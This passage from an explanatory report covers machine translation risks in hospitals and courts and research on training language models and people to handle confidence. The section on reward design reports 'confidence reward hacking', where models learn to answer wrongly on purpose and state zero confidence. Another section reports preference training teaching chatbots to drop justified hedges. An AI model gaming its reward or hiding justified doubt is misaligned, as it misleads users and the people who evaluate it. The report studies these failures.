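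The federal Court Interpreters Act requires judges to use certified interpreters in court hearings, but allows other qualified people when no certified interpreter is reasonably available. Without this exception, a hearing involving a rare language might be postponed indefinitely. The judge in the Kansas car search case instead distinguished between two purposes, asking simple questions and requesting consent.

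### The cost of waiting, or of no translation

Requiring a human works only if one is available. Briva-Iglesias cites evidence that professional interpreters still do better than most digital tools in complex care, but also describes a pilot of a digital platform for multilingual consultations in which a staff shortage was a major bottleneck. According to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), 28.5 million people in the United States had limited English proficiency in 2024. About half of the adults in this group report at least one language barrier in health care, and the group has poorer health outcomes, partly because of such barriers.

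The cost calculation should include delay. Suppose a harmful error costs 50 units, review costs 1, and waiting two days for a reviewed discharge sheet costs the family another 4. Waiting is then worthwhile only when the chance of a harmful error exceeds 5/50 = 10%. If no reviewer is available, the alternative is a sheet in English. If that costs the family 10 units, releasing the machine translation is better whenever the chance of a harmful error is below 20%. A rule that ignores these costs will withhold translations that would have done more good than harm.

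Professional translators also make serious errors, so the benefit of waiting for one depends on how much lower their error rate is than the machine's. In the Seattle results, using a professional lowered the share of sheets with a serious error by 12 percentage points in Spanish and 65 in Somali. If each faulty sheet costs 50 units, that reduction is worth about 6 units per Spanish sheet and 32 per Somali sheet, compared with a cost of 5 for review and delay. Waiting is clearly worthwhile in Somali, but the gain in Spanish is small enough to be due to chance. The costs are invented, and not every serious error would do the same harm, but modest changes in the costs would not remove the gap between the languages.

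Speakers of poorly served languages therefore have the most to gain from a strict rule, but they are also the most likely to wait for a translator. If a 2% threshold released 85% of Spanish sheets and 5% of Somali ones, 15% of Spanish-speaking families would have to wait, compared with 95% of Somali-speaking families. Briva-Iglesias warns that AI translation could make health care both more efficient and more unequal. Lowering the standard for Somali would not make families better off, because it would shorten their wait by giving more of them dangerous instructions.

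Hospitals can reduce the wait without lowering the standard. A hospital that releases most Spanish translations could spend the money it saves on translators' time on on-call translators for the languages whose translations it withholds. It could also have an interpreter explain the English sheet by telephone before the family leaves, then send the written translation later.

Much of the text also repeats. Of the 34 discharge instructions that Martos and colleagues studied, 27 consisted entirely of standard passages. The researchers avoided choosing the same template twice, so the share in everyday use may be higher. Professionals could translate those passages once into every language the hospital often needs, and staff could print them immediately. Somali-speaking families would then have to choose between a doubtful translation and a delay mainly for free-text instructions, which made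 up six of the 34 in this sample.

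## Training models to state confidence and people to check

Rules for withholding output depend on good confidence estimates, and someone still has to decide what to do with the output that isn't withheld. Researchers have tried to improve both the estimates and the decisions through training, so "calibration training" can mean either training a model to state well-calibrated confidence or training people to trust a system as often as it deserves.

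### Why models come to sound too sure

Developers usually train chatbots partly on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives lower scores to answers that express doubt, the chatbot learns to leave doubt out, even where it is justified.

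In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models by attaching a high confidence score to one copy of an answer and a low score to another. The reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, even when the answer was the worse one in its original pair. The chatbots they examined also stated higher confidence after preference training than before.

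Part of the bias comes from the people who compare the answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined several preference datasets and found hedging in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic certainty was also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so people were penalizing doubt rather than rewarding emphasis. A reward model trained on these datasets gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In an experiment in the same paper, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, so a chatbot can mislead people just by dropping its hedges.

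Those reward models are now old, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) found the same bias in newer ones, whose accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

Leng and colleagues corrected a reward model by training it to prefer high confidence on the better answer of each pair and low confidence on the worse one. On maths problems, this cut one chatbot's calibration error by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary preference training, and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. But the better answer was the one people preferred, so if they preferred a fluent wrong answer, the reward model would learn to favour high confidence in it.

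### A reward for honest confidence

Where software can check answers against known correct ones, developers can reward accuracy directly. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing in the same way as the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for misplaced confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

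reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of forecasts.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward if right 90% of the time | Average reward if right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

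A model that is right 90% of the time does better by stating 0.9, and one that is right half the time does better by stating 0.5. For any chance p of being right,

average reward = p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so accurate confidence always gives the highest average reward for a given answer. That average is p², which rises with p, so the model also gets more reward for giving the answer most likely to be right.

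The point for a right answer is essential because, with the penalty alone, a model could get the best possible score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating a confidence of 0. Under the full formula, that strategy still earns 0, but an honest attempt earns p², which is never below 0.

Other penalties can bring the problem back. Suppose the penalty were the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so it would score higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating 0% confidence, which scores 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and found that models can learn to do it on some questions when the reward allows it.

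Their results also connect Damani's reward to the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. The reward is equivalent to giving the model a test at every possible target, with lower targets counting for more. A model that states 70% confidence is in effect answering the tests with targets below 70% and declining the rest. Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, which tended to produce more cautious models. A hospital might prefer such a model if it fears a wrong dose more than an unnecessary call to an interpreter.

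### How well the reward worked

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, including trivia, science and maths. "Ranking" in the table is how often a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one, so assigning confidence at random would score 50%.

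| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Ranking, similar questions | Calibration error, other questions | Ranking, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 54% | 0.40 | 54% |
| Rewarded for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 50% | 0.46 | 50% |
| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 69% | 0.21 | 68% |

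The new reward nearly eliminated calibration error on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. The ranking scores, which matter more to someone deciding which answers to check, improved less. Ranking the ordinary model's answers by their average token probability worked slightly better on familiar questions (72%) but worse on unfamiliar ones (60%).

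The trained model also needed more computation. It wrote an average of 249 tokens per familiar question, compared with 92 for the ordinary model, because it reasoned about its own uncertainty. When the researchers told it to skip that reasoning, it wrote 113 tokens and its calibration error rose to 0.09.

Later work has mostly tried to make the stated numbers more informative. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that, on programming tasks, even models trained for calibration stated the same few confidence values for right and wrong answers. Its method calculates confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens instead of using a number the model writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a round of confidence training before reinforcement learning, which improved average calibration and ranking for all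 five methods it was combined with. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning. However, better scores on maths and programming do not show that readers make better decisions.

### Training on the reader's response

A single confidence score may suit a trivia answer, but a medical note or case summary makes many claims. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make well-calibrated forecasts. For example, among diagnoses that doctors give a 60% chance after reading the model's notes, about 60% should be right.

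The training has two steps. In the first, a model writes eight paragraphs for the same request, and another model merges them into one that states confidence according to how often each claim appeared. The first model then learns to write such paragraphs itself. In the second step, a simulated reader uses each new paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The main part of the reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. This penalizes confident mistakes heavily: a paragraph that leads the reader to assign 60% to the right diagnosis scores −0.51, while one that leads it to assign 5% scores −3.00. With the first step alone, the model would state a mistake it makes every time as a certainty. The second step can correct this because it uses known answers.

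*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) instead trains a model on whether a listener would accept its answers. The model writes ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and a second model plays the listener. Software blanks out the answer itself, so the listener must go by how confident the rest of the text sounds. The first model learns to make right answers sound confident enough to accept and wrong ones doubtful enough to reject. The method treats accepting a wrong answer as worse than rejecting a right one. Training can also change tone and detail, which readers may take as signs of knowledge even when the text never mentions confidence.

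Both methods did well in automatic tests. Simulated readers made better-calibrated and at least equally accurate forecasts with Band's method than with models trained only for factual accuracy, including on science and biomedical questions. In the LACIE tests, the simulated listener's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones rose by an average of 20.7 points across three models.

Band's model also wrote biographies in which a higher share of the claims were true, which the researchers attribute to the claims being less precise. Making a translation less precise cannot make it safer. "Take one tablet every few hours" is more likely to be correct than "every six hours", but a patient needs to know the exact interval.

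### What human readers did

Band and colleagues had crowdworkers read paragraphs for 1,008 trivia questions, and the workers' forecasts were also better calibrated when the paragraphs came from the trained model. This shows that the text conveyed the intended confidence, but not that people would act on it. The researchers told the workers to take the wording literally and ignore what they already knew. They had also selected workers who read such statements as intended, keeping 15 of the 117 who took the first test.

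LACIE did measure decisions, by having five people accept or reject trivia answers that a small model, Mistral-7B, gave before and after the training. It left out questions whose answers people already knew. The percentages and d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
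|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 of 42 (24%) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 0.27 |
| After training | 24 of 41 (59%) | 7 of 37 (19%) | 1.10 |

People rejected many more wrong answers but hardly any more right ones, so they became better at telling them apart, not just more suspicious. The gain in d′ is larger than the 0.67 that Ki and colleagues' participants got from backtranslation, though the tasks were too different for a fair comparison. Five people is a very small sample. The untrained model also rarely hedged, so a chatbot that already expresses some doubt would probably improve less.

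The trained model sometimes sounded more authoritative when it was right, even adding "Duh" to an answer about Pearl Harbor. This helps someone who uses only that model, but a person who learned to trust the tone could be worse off with another chatbot that also sounds authoritative when it is wrong.

### No test on translation yet

No published study has tested any of these three methods on translation, with or without human readers. The training needs software that can tell right answers from wrong ones. That is easy when the answer is "December", but a sentence can have many correct translations. Developers could use a quality estimator to check them, but the model might then learn to be confident about the fluent errors that the estimator misses. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) uses similar reinforcement learning, but to teach a quality estimator to score a translation and describe its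 errors, not to teach a translation model to state its own doubts.

Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, asked Aya23 and Llama3-70B, two models without calibration training, how confident they were in the words of their own translations from English into five languages. On F1, the measure that Lavie and colleagues used for marking errors, stated confidence averaged between 0.10 and 0.17, depending on the model and the form of the question. Token probabilities averaged 0.12 and random labels about 0.05. These scores are all too low for a doctor to rely on. But stated confidence and token probabilities hardly correlated, so combining them might catch more errors than using either alone.

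### Teaching people about machine translation

Bowker, O'Brien, Ehrensberger-Dow and other translation scholars argue that people need machine translation literacy, which means understanding how the software works, how it can fail and what risks any translation carries. Xiao and colleagues report that most efforts to teach it have been in universities, and that the general public is hard to reach because people's needs differ so much. They cite no measurement of how many more errors people catch after being taught.

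Some of the teaching is about writing text that is easy to translate, which is the subject of a chapter in Bowker and Buitrago Ciro's 2019 book on machine translation in research. A doctor who knows that "once" means "eleven" in Spanish can write "one time a day" instead. Removing this likely cause of error helps her more than advice to look out for mistakes in a language she cannot read.

Teaching people only that fluent translations can be wrong amounts to a general warning, and such warnings made no measurable difference in the research on repeated statements. It might also make people distrust all translations equally. Museum visitors became slightly less willing to reuse a translator after its errors misled them, but this does not show that they could find those errors. Xiao and colleagues suggest turning such experiments into lessons, because people can then experience the effect of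 a mistranslation without real harm, but they did not measure what the visitors learned.

### Practice with immediate feedback

There is better evidence that people can learn to read a system's confidence scores. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to make 50 judgements each. Participants saw an AI's answer about which colour of moving dots was most numerous, along with its confidence score, and decided whether the answer was right. They got feedback immediately after each decision. The colours were equally numerous, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

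One group saw ordinary confidence scores, a second saw scores that were consistently too high, and a third saw scores that were consistently too low. For a fourth group, higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong. The table compares the first ten judgements with the last ten, with d′ calculated from the group averages.

| Type of confidence score | Judgements | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
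|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | First ten | 52% | 28% | 0.63 |
| Ordinary | Last ten | 82% | 10% | 2.20 |
| Reversed | First ten | 32% | 49% | −0.44 |
| Reversed | Last ten | 65% | 27% | 1.00 |

With practice, people rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones, so they became better at detecting errors rather than just more suspicious. They also learned to correct for an overconfident AI, accepting 62% of its wrong answers at the start and 19% by the end. The reversed scores were much harder to learn, and 44% of the group given them had not clearly learned the pattern by the later judgements.

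The experiment made learning unusually easy, because half of the AI's answers were wrong and someone who used the scores perfectly could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. The model that Damani and colleagues trained ranked right answers above wrong ones only 68% of the time on unfamiliar questions. If half its answers were wrong and its scores followed bell curves, someone using the scores perfectly would judge only about 63% of the answers correctly. Practice can teach people to use a confidence score only as well as the information in it allows.

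It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. The whole session took a median of nine minutes, and the researchers did not test people again. *Relying on the Unreliable* suggests that early experience matters. In its experiments, groups of 25 people decided over 50 rounds whether to rely on trivia answers that began with phrases such as "I'm certain". When the wording was reliable throughout, 97% of decisions were correct. Another group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and was 86% correct in the last 30, when the wording was reliable again. A group that had instead seen five hesitant right answers recovered to 98%.

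A hospital could make a similar practice set from its own discharge sheets. A translator would mark 50 machine translations as right or wrong, and every new doctor could use the same set with the hospital's own quality labels. This would mainly require the translator's time. The hospital would need a new set whenever it changed its translation software or added a language, because doctors would be learning about one system's errors.

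### Judging before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by requiring them to give their own answer first. *To trust or to think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that it can reduce over-reliance on AI. Xiao and colleagues call the approach promising but say researchers still have to work out how to adapt it to translation.

Everyone in the experiment by Ki and colleagues judged first, so the experiment cannot show whether judging first helped. Participants took a median of 15 minutes to judge 20 translations twice, or about 45 seconds per translation. At that rate, a 100-sentence statement would take 75 minutes.

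Judging first should help most when people have their own evidence. A bilingual reviewer could note the numbers, negations and people in a source sentence before opening the machine's version, and would then probably notice a missing "not". A caseworker who conducted an asylum interview could list its main events before reading the summary, and might then spot an omission. An official with only the English version of a Pashto statement could list what the applicant said at interview, but this could backfire. She would see that "I" had become "we" and might conclude, as the judge did, that the applicant was inconsistent.

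### What training cannot give someone who does not read the language

Practice cannot teach an English speaker to tell from a fluent English sentence that the Pashto original used "I". If nothing in the text or the rest of the file distinguishes a wrong translation from a right one, her sensitivity (d′) to that error is zero. Training can make her more suspicious, but it can't help her pick out the wrong translations. If she sends 30% of such sentences to an interpreter, she will catch about 30% of the errors.

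Training can still teach staff which translations to doubt most. An office where nobody reads Spanish or Pashto might have 500 Spanish translations, 2% of which contain a serious error, and 500 Pashto ones, 20% of which do. It can afford to have an interpreter check 300 of them. If staff choose at random, the interpreter will find about 33 of the 110 errors. If staff have learned that the software is much worse in Pashto and send only Pashto translations, the interpreter will find about 60 and the other 50 will go undetected.
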